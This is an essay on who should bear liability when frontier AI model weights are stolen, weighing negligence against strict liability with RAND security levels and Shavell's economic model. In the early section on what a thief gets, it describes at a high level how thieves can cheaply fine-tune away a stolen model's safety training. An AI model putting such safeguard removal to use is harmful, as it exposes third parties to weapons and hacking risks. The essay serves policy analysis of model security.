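# Liability for stolen AI models when no security can stop a state attacker

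## Stolen model weights and the two kinds of liability

Liability for stolen AI models determines who pays when someone steals a trained AI model and uses it to injure other people. The most capable thieves are foreign states, which are hard to sue. The developer, meaning the company that trained the model and keeps it on its computers, could be made to pay instead. If nobody pays, the injured bear the loss themselves. The argument is mostly about the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable current models, known as frontier models.

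In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a model bill for American states. The bill would classify the development, training and release of a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity. Under American law, anyone who carries on such an activity is liable for the harm it causes, however careful they were.

### What the thief gets

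A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which set how strongly the artificial neurons in its network influence one another. Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?* describes them as the model's "knowledge". The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan explains how they work in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A computer turns the input, such as a question, into numbers, multiplies those numbers by one grid of weights after another, and turns the result back into words. The weights start out more or less random, and a training program adjusts them, rather than an engineer choosing them by hand. The program gives the model the opening words of a sentence, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly to improve the next guess. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model guesses well. Further training enables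 it to answer questions, write software or carry out a plan.

All of this is expensive, and the weights are the result. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Reproducing such a model from scratch takes chips, data and training methods. A thief who has copied the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the layout the weights fit into, and computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND put the cost of the computing power in 2024 at less than half a cent for about 750 words of text.

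A thief who copies a model's weights gets all or nearly all of its capability. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice than copying a few documents, but they are still just files. The developer keeps the original but cannot recall the copy. RAND knows of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that leaked and could not be recalled. The press reports it cites concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

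A thief with a stolen copy of the model also escapes the developer's supervision. Ordinary customers of a closed model never receive the weights. They use the model through a website or connect their own software to the developer's servers, so the developer can look for suspicious requests, ask for proof of identity or close an account.

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a stolen copy keeps that training because it is part of the weights. But the thief can undo it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on examples the thief chooses. Ramakrishnan writes that this takes only "a modicum of technical sophistication", and cites an experiment in which Pranav Gade and colleagues cheaply removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive such tampering but have not yet succeeded. The NTIA,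 an agency of the US Commerce Department, points out that developers who publish their weights can no longer see what users do or withdraw their access. The same technical limits apply when weights are stolen.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post, Banerjee considers why a state would steal a model and finds the commercial motives weak. A country such as Russia lacks the chips to sell access to a stolen model more cheaply than OpenAI does. Publishing the model would hurt the state diplomatically by revealing that it was the thief. Two other motives look stronger to Banerjee. A state could strip out the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons development, or it could steal an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research.

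Theft of an unreleased model could also give attackers a tool that was meant to reach defenders first. Ramakrishnan reports that Anthropic held back a recent model from the public because of its hacking ability, and first gave access to selected parties, including organisations that look after critical infrastructure. Such a staged release is meant to let defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers can look for them.

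### The developer's loss and everyone else's

Stealing a model's weights causes two separate harms, the first of which is to the developer. The developer has spent a great deal on the model, and its advantage over competitors depends on their not having it. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* treats weights as core intellectual property and lists replication of the model among the consequences of a theft.

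The other injury falls on strangers. If the thief uses the model to break into a hospital's computers or design a weapon, the people harmed may never have dealt with the developer or even heard of the model, since a model can be stolen before it is released. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier development, also says that the dangers arise during development and not only once people adopt a system. The possible harms are serious. By Ramakrishnan's account, OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

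Who bears a loss affects who has a reason to prevent it. The Berkman Klein Center's *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law*, a Harvard teaching text, gives the example of a homeowner whose chimney has a one per cent chance of throwing sparks that burn a roof and do $10,000 of damage. That risk costs $100 on average, and a device that catches the sparks costs $80. If the roof at risk is the homeowner's own, an attentive homeowner buys the device without any prompting from the law. If the roof is the neighbour's, the device is still worth buying for the two households together, but the homeowner would pay the $80 and the neighbour would get the benefit, so a homeowner who thinks only of money does not buy it.

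Economists call the harm that stolen weights cause to third parties an external harm, because it falls on people other than the developer, who decides how much risk to run and does not pay for that harm unless the law requires it. The developer already bears the loss of its own investment and lead, so only the harm to third parties gives an economic reason to make it pay.

A developer that protects its weights out of self-interest also protects the public to some extent, because the same security measures guard against both losses. RAND acknowledges that companies have always had a commercial motive for security. But the two losses may differ in size. If Banerjee is right that a state would gain little from selling access to a stolen model, the developer might lose few customers to a theft that exposes other people to a great deal of harm. A theft that let a foreign competitor catch up would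 hurt the developer much more, and its own interest would then justify spending more on security. The developer's private loss does not measure the public's potential loss in either case.

### Negligence and strict liability

Such harms fall under tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever caused their injury. Tort law has two main rules for deciding when that person must pay.

The usual rule is negligence, under which a defendant is liable only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A court compares what the defendant did with what a "reasonable person" would have done in the same position (Hyperdimensional, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*). Economists usually define a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. By this test, a homeowner who refuses to spend $80 to spare the neighbour an average loss of $100 is negligent,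 and must pay if the neighbour's roof burns.

A small change to the example shows where liability for negligence ends. Suppose nobody sells an affordable spark catcher, but a $30 coat of fireproof paint on the neighbour's roof cuts the average loss from $100 to $10. A second coat would also cost $30 but remove only the last $10 of risk, so a sensible person paints once. The remaining $10 is the residual risk, the risk left after every precaution worth its cost. If a spark still burns the roof, the homeowner took reasonable care and owes nothing. The neighbour bears the actual loss of $10,000, not the $10 average.

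Strict liability is liability for harm caused by an activity even when the person carrying it out took all reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of someone struck by rubble from nearby blasting. The blaster owes that person compensation even after taking reasonable precautions. Tunnels and mines need blasting, but as Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* points out, some debris may land in unexpected places whatever the crew does. Strict liability makes the blaster bear this remaining risk, which would fall on bystanders under negligence.

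In the United States, negligence is the default form of tort liability, and Ramakrishnan considers it the only one that clearly applies to AI developers at present. In one of his hypothetical cases, a developer guards its weights poorly against its own staff, and an employee steals them and uses the model to kill many people. The victims could sue the developer for negligence, but not under products liability, the body of law for defective goods, because the developer had neither sold nor distributed anything. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think it plausible that developers should have a duty to secure the weights of sufficiently dangerous models against criminals and "geopolitical adversaries". Because this would be a duty of care, a developer that met it and lost its weights anyway would not be liable for negligence.

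### How carefully, and how much

People can make an accident less likely by taking more care or by doing less of the activity that might cause it. In the standard example, a driver can slow down, maintain the brakes and watch the road, or can drive fewer miles. The care level is how much precaution someone takes each time they carry out an activity, and the activity level is how much of the activity they do, including whether they do it at all. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* separates the two because care may not remove all of the risk, and doing less of the activity reduces whatever risk remains.

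The two liability rules treat mileage differently. Ramakrishnan imagines a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is a little prettier than the short one. The extra miles put pedestrians in some extra danger, yet few judges, if any, would let a jury find the driver negligent for choosing that route if the driving itself was careful. The Berkman Klein Center notes that courts could in principle consider how much someone drives but rarely do, largely because they cannot tell what the right amount would be. A careful driver under a negligence rule can therefore ignore the danger that each additional trip creates for others.

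If the same driver is strictly liable, they must pay for any accidents they cause, even when they drive well. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that this gives drivers a reason to consider how much they drive as well as how carefully. They would give up trips that are worth less to them than the danger the trips create, which might include a scenic drive but probably not the drive to work. Drivers who are especially afraid of a large bill might also give up trips worth making, as the Berkman Klein Center warns.

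For a developer, care includes limiting which employees can access the weights and isolating the computers that hold them. Activity covers whether it trains frontier models at all, how many it trains, and how long it keeps them. The line between care and activity is blurrier here than it is for driving. Ramakrishnan observes that one can describe releasing a risky model either as too much of an activity or as carelessness in carrying it out, and he finds the second more natural.

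### Who ends up in court, and for what

When a state steals model weights, a lawsuit usually cannot reach the main wrongdoer. American courts generally treat foreign governments as immune. There are exceptions, but a plaintiff who qualified for one would still have to find property to seize. The officers who carried out the theft would be in their home country, protected by the government that sent them. The developer is the likely defendant because it must answer a summons and has assets a court can reach.

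The reasoning about liability holds only if a court will hear the claim, the injured parties can prove the theft, and the court can put a value on the harm.

The case for liability is straightforward when better security can stop the thief, as it can with a careless employee or an ordinary criminal gang. A developer that must pay for the harm has a reason to buy that security. An intelligence service with ample money, expert staff and years to spend may be different. RAND grades the protection of model weights on a scale of five security levels and reserves the highest for such an attacker's most important operations. If nothing a developer can afford would reliably keep such an attacker out, a developer that had already taken every reasonable precaution would not have to do more under negligence. Strict liability would still make it pay for the harm, but more spending on security would barely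 lower the risk. That leaves the question of what else liability would achieve.

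## Whether affordable security can stop a state attacker

The case for using liability for something other than encouraging better security depends on the claim that a determined state can get past any protection a developer can afford. Most of the public evidence on that claim uses the five-level scale that RAND published in 2024.

### RAND's five levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. Some go through software, others through employees, suppliers or the building. The researchers sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill, then described the level of security that would stop each group. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

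| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, login checks beyond a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
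| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, staged thefts to test the defences, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

Two levels on this scale cover attacks by states. SL4 covers standard operations, of which RAND estimates the top countries can run more than 100 a year, and SL5 covers the few operations that matter most to them. Whether a developer can keep out China, for example, therefore depends partly on how badly China wants the model. Neither level guarantees protection. An SL4 system can "likely" stop most standard operations, and a system meets SL5 if someone could plausibly claim that it stops most top-priority ones.

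In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. Some of the work would take years, and reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. RAND had left out measures that needed novel research, so the difficulty was mostly engineering, construction and staffing.

A model is hardest to protect when it is on sale, because customers reach it over the internet and the developer cannot completely disconnect the computers that run it. RAND recommended developing special hardware that would let a model answer customers while restricting other access to the weights.

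### Later estimates of time and cost

Nevo, that study's lead author, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo proposes that the US government test the technology at small pilot sites, then own the full-scale centres and run them in partnership with companies. The paper says the country would still be years away from being able to protect its AI systems against hostile states, even if American security depended on it tomorrow.

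The figure covers the cost of whole data centres, which developers would presumably build anyway, so the extra cost of making them secure should be smaller. Nevo does not separate the two costs.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security staff from AI companies, has been working on the details of SL5 since March 2025. In a talk that May, *Security* (2025), its co-leader Thiergart said the aim was for American developers to be able to deploy SL5 within three years. The group's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), followed in March 2026 and gives the target as 2028 or 2029, so the date has slipped slightly, if at all. An undated forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, suggests that the research and development could take five years.

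Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their design keeps the weights in closed-off parts of a network that has no outside connection. Only approved code runs there, and a physical limit on the connection stops large files from leaving quickly.

The draft standard starts with what takes longest to prepare, such as secure buildings and better chips. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that the next step should be confidential computing, in which hardware protects the weights even while the model is running. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial AI chips still fell short, and that their makers' security plans did not cover physical attacks. Adding the missing features takes years. The Task Force hopes a developer that prepares early could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

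Such security would also be inconvenient for developers. Training one model across several distant data centres might become impractical, because developers would have to move large amounts of data on encrypted storage devices instead of over a network. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough, or whether the government would have to be involved.

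### Where developers stand

Developers are well short of SL5. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Its sources were two people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). A company at SL3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers. The Hindustan Times reported the same finding in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, said that neither had fully reached even SL3.

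Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact level, since an outsider may miss gaps as well as protections that the company keeps secret. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report.

Anthropic largely agrees with its critics about state attackers, though, as it set out in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to a security blog's reading of the report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic aims its current protections at criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and states that combine previously unknown software flaws in new ways. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet meet the higher standard of protecting against those attackers.

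This does not exclude every attack by a state. Anthropic applied the same protections, which it calls ASL-3, when it released its model Claude Opus 4. According to its notice at the time, which AI for Less Suffering quotes, the scope of these protections included states that use known methods.

Anthropic lists ten security controls for its model weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave and a rule that two people must approve access. It withheld its caveats on six of them, as ai.rud.is notes, so outsiders cannot tell how well the controls work.

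Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that developers could do much more and should be required to. She sees a mismatch between what they say about the risks and what they spend on security. Their published plans partly support this. When Nevo reviewed the plans, Google DeepMind intended to apply only SL2 protection to models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 would not stop a criminal syndicate.

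Neuberger's view is compatible with RAND's. A developer at SL3 cannot reach SL5 this year, but it can work towards SL4, which RAND never called impossible. Anthropic names SL4 in its recommendations to the industry, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi.

### Three meanings of "cannot be stopped"

People who say that nobody can stop a state attacker may mean that no security would work at any price. Some of the experts RAND interviewed believed this, doubting that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Others thought that the SL3 measures would already stop everyone. Good data are probably scarce, since the experts disagreed so widely.

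Past break-ins give some support to the view that affordable security cannot stop a state attacker. Attackers have got into American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. Many national security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. But successful defences are rarely reported either, so we cannot tell from known break-ins how often attacks succeed. Model weights are also easier to guard than most secrets, because few people ever need a full copy and nobody can memorise one.

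Another possible meaning is that security works but costs more than the harm it prevents, which depends on how large the harm is. Suppose, with invented figures, that SL5 costs a developer an extra $4 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a harmful theft from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. If the theft would do $20 billion of damage, the security prevents $1.6 billion of expected harm a year, which is less than it costs, but at $100 billion of damage it prevents $8 billion and is well worth buying. Anyone who expects a stolen model to cause a catastrophe will therefore find it hard to argue that strong security is too expensive.

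A later RAND study of how to protect AI research ideas leaves this weighing of costs and benefits to each organisation. A developer that weighs them for itself has little reason to count harm to strangers. Nevo also points out that a company falls behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they do not. The company may count the sales it loses to them as a cost, though for society they are mostly a transfer. Much of that loss would disappear if every competitor had to meet the same standard.

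The evidence best supports the narrower claim that strong security is possible, but only after years of work and with government help. RAND, Nevo and the Task Force all take roughly this position. The help would include things a company cannot simply buy. Nevo wants intelligence agencies to share what they know about threats and to test the systems every three months by attacking them with techniques that commercial testers cannot reproduce.

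These estimates are not independent, however. Nevo led the RAND study, and the Task Force took its definition of SL5 from that study. No existing data centre meets SL5 while making full use of a frontier model, so all three estimates are predictions of how well an untested design would work.

### What partial security buys

Security that fails against the best attacker can still stop weaker ones, such as criminal gangs, which could also do great harm with a stolen model. It may even stop a state that does not make the theft a top priority.

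Security can also slow a thief down by limiting how fast data can leave. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, copying them out at ten megabytes a second would take a little over two days. At a hundredth of that speed, it would take more than seven months. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

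A slow theft gives the developer more time to notice it, but only if someone is monitoring the right systems. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to some of its models, including Mythos Preview. ai.rud.is reports that they could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never reached the weights. Skilled state groups are harder to spot, and RAND warns that most of their intrusions go undiscovered for years.

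Better security also makes theft more expensive. The expense may not deter a state much, because the state has already paid for its hacking tools and can reuse them. But even the most advanced states rarely carry out their most demanding operations, and they risk revealing a secret software flaw each time they exploit it. If stealing a model required one of those operations, a state might choose another target. So a developer's spending on security can lower the risk from states even when it cannot bring that risk close to zero.

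### Whether AI helps the attacker or the defender

AI models can now find software flaws, which could help attackers or defenders, but current warnings mostly concern attackers. In March 2026 three security experts said that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). In June an alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI able to overwhelm government and business defences was months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*).

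The attacker's advantage is largely speed. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as AI finds it, whereas a defender has to write a fix, test it and install it everywhere. Two US senators told the White House's intelligence chief in November that testing and installation alone can take weeks or months (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*).

AI may also give weaker attackers some of the abilities of states. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes attackers who use AI to work faster and with fewer resources. According to CyberScoop's summary of the report, AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. The evidence does not support so strong a claim about weight theft, since a lone criminal still lacks a state's spies and access to suppliers. But if criminals do become more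 capable, the measures that count as SL3 today will stop fewer of them.

Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent, and ai.rud.is calls its reasons plausible. Developers keep adding data centres run by companies whose security varies, and AI is improving faster than defences are. As developers close off other ways to obtain a model's abilities, such as training a copy on its answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

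Defenders may fare better in the longer term. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, argues that AI is exposing old weaknesses rather than creating new ones (reported in Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). If he is right, each repair removes a flaw that a state might already have known about.

AI developers are also better placed than most defenders. They can use their strongest models to find software flaws before outsiders get those models, and they can keep weights on computers that run very little software. A hospital, by contrast, has thousands of programs to repair and cannot switch most of them off. Still, finding software flaws does not protect against a bribed employee or a chip tampered with before delivery, so AI alone will not get a developer to SL5.

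### How far the premise holds

The premise that no security can stop a state attacker is true for now of top-priority operations by the most capable states. No developer can buy SL5 today at any price, and the people trying to make it available do not expect to finish before 2028. The premise is much weaker for the standard state operations that SL4 should mostly stop. Developers at or below SL3 can still improve their security, and liability could give them a reason to do so.

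The best evidence against the premise would be a working SL5 data centre that government hackers had tried hard but failed to steal from. Whether a developer could afford that security would depend on how much it added to the cost of an ordinary data centre and how much of that the government paid. If AI chips came with the missing protections and the government helped to vet staff, a single developer might be able to afford the rest. If the hackers kept getting in, that would support the experts who told RAND that no system would withstand a state attack.

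## How liability works when more care does not help

Strict liability gives a developer a reason to hold fewer models, just as it gives a driver a reason to drive less. The mathematics behind this, from Shavell's 1980 article, applies almost unchanged to stolen models.

### Care and activity in one formula

In the simplest case only the injurer can prevent the accident. The injurer carries out an activity s times. For a developer, s could be the number of frontier models it holds. The activity is worth b(s) to the injurer, and each repetition adds less than the one before. Each time, the injurer spends x on care. An accident then happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, and it does harm h. Each repetition therefore costs society x + p(x)h, the money spent on care plus the expected harm. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, takes the social goal to be the largest possible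 value of

b(s) − s[x + p(x)h].

Finding the largest value takes two steps. Whatever s is, the best level of care is the one that makes x + p(x)h smallest. Call it x*. At that point another dollar of care would prevent only about a dollar of expected harm. The second step is to choose s. One more repetition is worthwhile as long as it adds more than it costs, so the best activity level, s*, is where

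b′(s*) = x* + p(x*)h.

Here b′(s) means the value of one more repetition.

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for care and for all the harm, and keeps the benefit. Its profit, b(s) − s[x + p(x)h], equals social welfare, so an injurer that cares only about profit will choose the socially optimal x* and s*.

Suppose courts apply a negligence rule and treat x* as reasonable care. An injurer that spends x* owes nothing for an accident, so it gains nothing by spending more. If it spends less, it is liable, and each repetition costs it x + p(x)h. That is at least x* + p(x*)h, which is more than x*. The injurer therefore spends exactly x*, the right amount.

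However, the injurer's activity level is too high. A careful injurer's profit is b(s) − sx*, so the injurer expands its activity until b′(s) = x*. This condition omits the residual risk, p(x*)h, because the injurer does not pay for it, and activity therefore exceeds s*.

*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives a numerical example that could describe walking a dog that sometimes bites. Each walk costs the owner 3 in care and still leaves an expected harm of 10. One walk is worth 40 to the owner, two are worth 60 and three are worth 69. The second walk therefore adds 20, which is more than the combined 13 in care and expected harm, but the third adds only 9. Under strict liability the owner pays for both care and harm, so he stops after two walks. A careful owner under negligence pays only the 3 for care, so he takes the third walk as well.

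Shavell thinks the extra activity matters little for things like mowing a lawn, where reasonable care removes most of the danger, but matters a good deal for blasting.

Developers sell access to their models, so customers may pay part of the cost of liability. Shavell uses taxis to analyze this case. Under negligence, careful taxi drivers pay nothing for accidents, so competition keeps fares down to the cost of running the taxis, and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected harm to pedestrians, and people take fewer rides. Shavell assumes perfect competition to keep monopoly out of the problem, but that assumption fits poorly with a market that has only a handful of frontier developers.

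### Two kinds of thief

The formula so far has a single probability, which care reduces. A model faces at least two kinds of thief, and security works much better against criminals than against a determined state. Let c(x) be the chance that criminals steal the model, which falls as the developer spends more on security. Let p be the chance that a state steals it, now a fixed number. If either theft would do harm h, and we ignore the small chance of both, each model costs society

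x + c(x)h + ph.

The last term is the same however much the developer spends, so it doesn't affect how much security to buy. The developer should spend until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm from criminals, and it will do so under either rule.

The two rules differ in what the developer pays for holding one more model. Under negligence, it pays x* for security and nothing for state theft. Under strict liability, it also pays for the expected harm from theft by criminals, c(x*)h, and by states, ph, for a total of x* + c(x*)h + ph. If basic security removes most of the risk from criminals, nearly all of the difference is ph.

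Strict liability acts as a tax here because the developer expects to pay ph for each model it holds, however good its security, and can avoid the payment only by holding fewer models. In a note to the 1980 article, Shavell points out that combining a negligence rule with an actual tax on the activity could also produce the right result.

A developer would pay a tax every year, but under strict liability it would pay nothing in most years and h in a year when the harm occurs. To set the tax, a government would have to estimate p in advance. Under strict liability, the developer makes that estimate itself, and a court only has to measure the harm after it happens.

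Negligence covers some thefts by states. Ramakrishnan (2026) gives the example of a foreign adversary that intercepts a model because the developer took too little care in sending it to a government for classified testing. So p should include only the state thefts that reasonable care would not have stopped.

Even a careless developer might escape liability for a theft that no security could have stopped. Ramakrishnan explains that a plaintiff must normally show that the defendant's carelessness caused the injury, and the developer could argue that the state would have succeeded anyway. But courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear, so the developer could not count on this defense.

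### An example with three models

Suppose a developer could hold three models that would earn it $6 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion. The figures are invented and all cover the same period. Each model needs basic security costing $0.1 billion, which keeps criminals out and satisfies the courts' standard of reasonable care. A state still has a 2 per cent chance of stealing each model and doing $100 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $2 billion per model.

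Another $1 billion of security would lower that chance only to 1.9 per cent, preventing $0.1 billion of expected harm, a tenth of its cost. A court applying the economic test for negligence would not require it. A developer under strict liability would not buy it either, because it would save the developer only $0.1 billion in expected damages.

| Model's earnings | Basic security | Expected harm | Developer's profit under negligence | Developer's profit under strict liability |
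|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6bn | $0.1bn | $2bn | $5.9bn | $3.9bn |
| $3bn | $0.1bn | $2bn | $2.9bn | $0.9bn |
| $1bn | $0.1bn | $2bn | $0.9bn | −$1.1bn |

All three models make money under negligence, so the developer holds all three. Under strict liability, the developer holds only two because the third would lose $1.1 billion.

Two is also the best number of models for society. Earnings minus security and expected harm come to $3.9 billion with only the first model, $4.8 billion with two, and $3.7 billion with three. The third model earns its owner $1 billion but costs $2.1 billion in security and expected harm to others.

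Strict liability lowers the expected harm from $6 billion to $4 billion only because the developer gives up one of its three models. The two it keeps are no safer than before. It would have held those two anyway, so the $4 billion it expects to pay in damages on them compensates victims but does not prevent any harm.

Courts could try to get the same result under negligence by requiring more security than is worth its cost. In Shavell's model, the best standard of care under negligence is somewhat higher than x*, because expensive precautions make the activity less attractive. In this example, though, if courts required the extra $1 billion of security, the developer would drop the third model because it would lose money, but would also spend $1 billion on each of the other two for almost no benefit. The total for society would be $3 billion, less than the $3.7 billion under ordinary negligence.

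### What the example assumes

The result assumes that the developer can pay $100 billion and that a model's earnings equal its full value, so that nobody else gains from it without paying. If either assumption fails, two may no longer be the right number, or strict liability may not produce it.

Courts must also set damages correctly, though in this example a wide range would work. The developer drops the third model if it expects damages of more than $45 billion per theft, and keeps the second if it expects less than $145 billion. Any award between those amounts leads it to keep the right models. With many models of similar value, the range would be narrower, because a small error in damages would change the developer's decision about some of them.

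As Shavell notes in the abstract, the 1980 article also leaves out who bears the risk, what the legal system costs to run, and how wealth is distributed. He assumes everyone is risk neutral, so a 2 per cent chance of paying $100 billion is no worse to them than a certain bill of $2 billion. A risk-averse developer might drop the second model as well, even though society would be better off with it.

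Legal costs matter because strict liability produces a claim after every harmful theft. With two models, the chance of a theft is roughly 4 per cent, and strict liability is better than negligence by $1.1 billion. That advantage would disappear if legal costs per theft were about $27 billion higher under strict liability than under negligence. Negligence suits are expensive too, since the court has to examine the developer's security as well as the harm.

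In Shavell's formula, expected harm also rises in proportion to activity, which is reasonable for miles driven but may be wrong for models. Suppose a single break-in would take all three models, and a thief who had the first two could do only $40 billion more damage with the third. Holding the third would then add $0.8 billion of expected harm instead of $2 billion, making it barely worth having. A developer that pays for the actual harm would keep it, but a flat tax of $2 billion per model would lead the developer to give it up.

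Finally, courts cannot control s under the formula. Ramakrishnan disputes this for AI, arguing that a court can find an activity itself negligent if no amount of care makes its risk reasonable.

### When victims or the government can reduce the risk

We have assumed so far that victims cannot protect themselves. In practice, a hospital can keep offline copies of its records, and a bank can fix flaws in its software before an attacker finds them. These precautions don't stop a state from stealing a model, but they reduce h.

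Victims who expect full compensation have no financial reason to take precautions. The usual legal remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a victim who failed to take reasonable care cannot recover damages. Shavell finds that when victims can influence the risk, strict liability is always better with this defence than without it.

In the example of the three models, suppose potential victims could together spend $1 billion on precautions that would cut the harm from any theft to $60 billion. The expected harm would then be $1.2 billion per model, and the third model would still not be worth holding.

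| Rule | Models held | Victims take precautions? | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability without the defence | 2 | No | $4.8bn |
| Negligence | 3 | Yes | $5.1bn |
| Strict liability with the defence | 2 | Yes | $5.4bn |

Negligence now does better than plain strict liability because victims bear their own losses and so protect themselves, though it still leads to one model too many. With the defence, strict liability is again the best of the three rules.

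Even with the defence, a careful victim who can count on compensation may do too much of the activity that exposes them to harm. A company might connect more of its machinery to the internet, for example, knowing that someone else will pay if an attacker breaks it. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the harm and on how careful each side was can get both sides' activity levels right. The developer holds the right number of models only if it bears the whole loss, and victims limit their exposure correctly only if they bear the whole loss too, but a liability rule can only divide one loss between them.

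The law could avoid this problem by separating what the developer pays from what the victims receive. Shavell notes that both would have the right incentives if the developer paid the state for the harm and the victims bore their own losses. But victims without insurance would then go uncompensated, and such a rule would be hard to defend after a catastrophe.

Another option is to split the loss when both sides were careful. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, find that this can work better than putting it all on one side, especially when the two sides are similar in the risks they create and can avoid. In their scheme the split applies only to people who were careful, so it need not weaken the incentive to take care, which is the usual objection to letting people pay only part of a loss.

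Developers and the potential victims of stolen models are not in very similar positions. Shavell observes that the law tends to impose strict liability when the injurer does something unusual and dangerous while the victims are living ordinary lives. Training a frontier model is unusual, and most of the people a stolen model might hurt could not sensibly cut back on what exposes them, such as using a hospital or the public water supply. The victims' precautions matter more than their activity levels, and most of those precautions are controlled by organisations that already have other reasons to take them.

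The government, by contrast, may be able to reduce p, for example by catching spies or sharing what it knows about planned attacks. Suppose it could spend $0.5 billion to cut the chance of state theft from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Expected harm would drop to $0.5 billion per model, and the third model would become worth holding. The total for society with three models would be $7.7 billion after paying for the government's work, compared with $4.8 billion for two models without it, so in this case better counter-intelligence does more good than holding fewer models.

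Strict liability would adjust to this without any change in the law. The developer's expected damages would fall with the risk, and it would keep the third model. It would also have good reason to ask for the government's help, and even to pay for it, because the help would raise its profit by $3.4 billion. Under negligence, the developer would want the help only to protect its own investment. Neither rule makes the government bear any of the cost, so whether it acts depends on other pressures.

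### When extra security does work

Strict liability works mainly as a tax only if security is nearly useless against states, but the case for strict liability doesn't depend on that. In the example, the extra $1 billion of security is worth buying if it lowers the chance of theft by more than one percentage point, and a developer that must pay for all the harm will want to know whether it does.

Suppose it would cut the chance from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, saving $1.5 billion in expected damages per model. Under strict liability, the developer would buy it for the first two models and still drop the third, which would cost $1.6 billion in security and expected harm but earn $1 billion. The total for society would rise from $4.8 billion to $5.8 billion.

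A negligence court that knew all this would require the extra security, and the developer would comply. The developer would drop the third model too, because security would cost $1.1 billion, more than the model earned. The two rules would then lead to the same result, but only because security is so expensive here. If security cost less, a careful developer under negligence might again hold a model that was not worth its risk.

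But the court may not know how well the security works. RAND's own experts disagreed about that, and developers keep some of the details secret. If the court wrongly accepted basic security as reasonable, the developer would hold all three models without the extra protection, and the total would be $3.7 billion. A court applying strict liability cannot make this mistake, because the developer judges the security instead and pays if its judgement is wrong.

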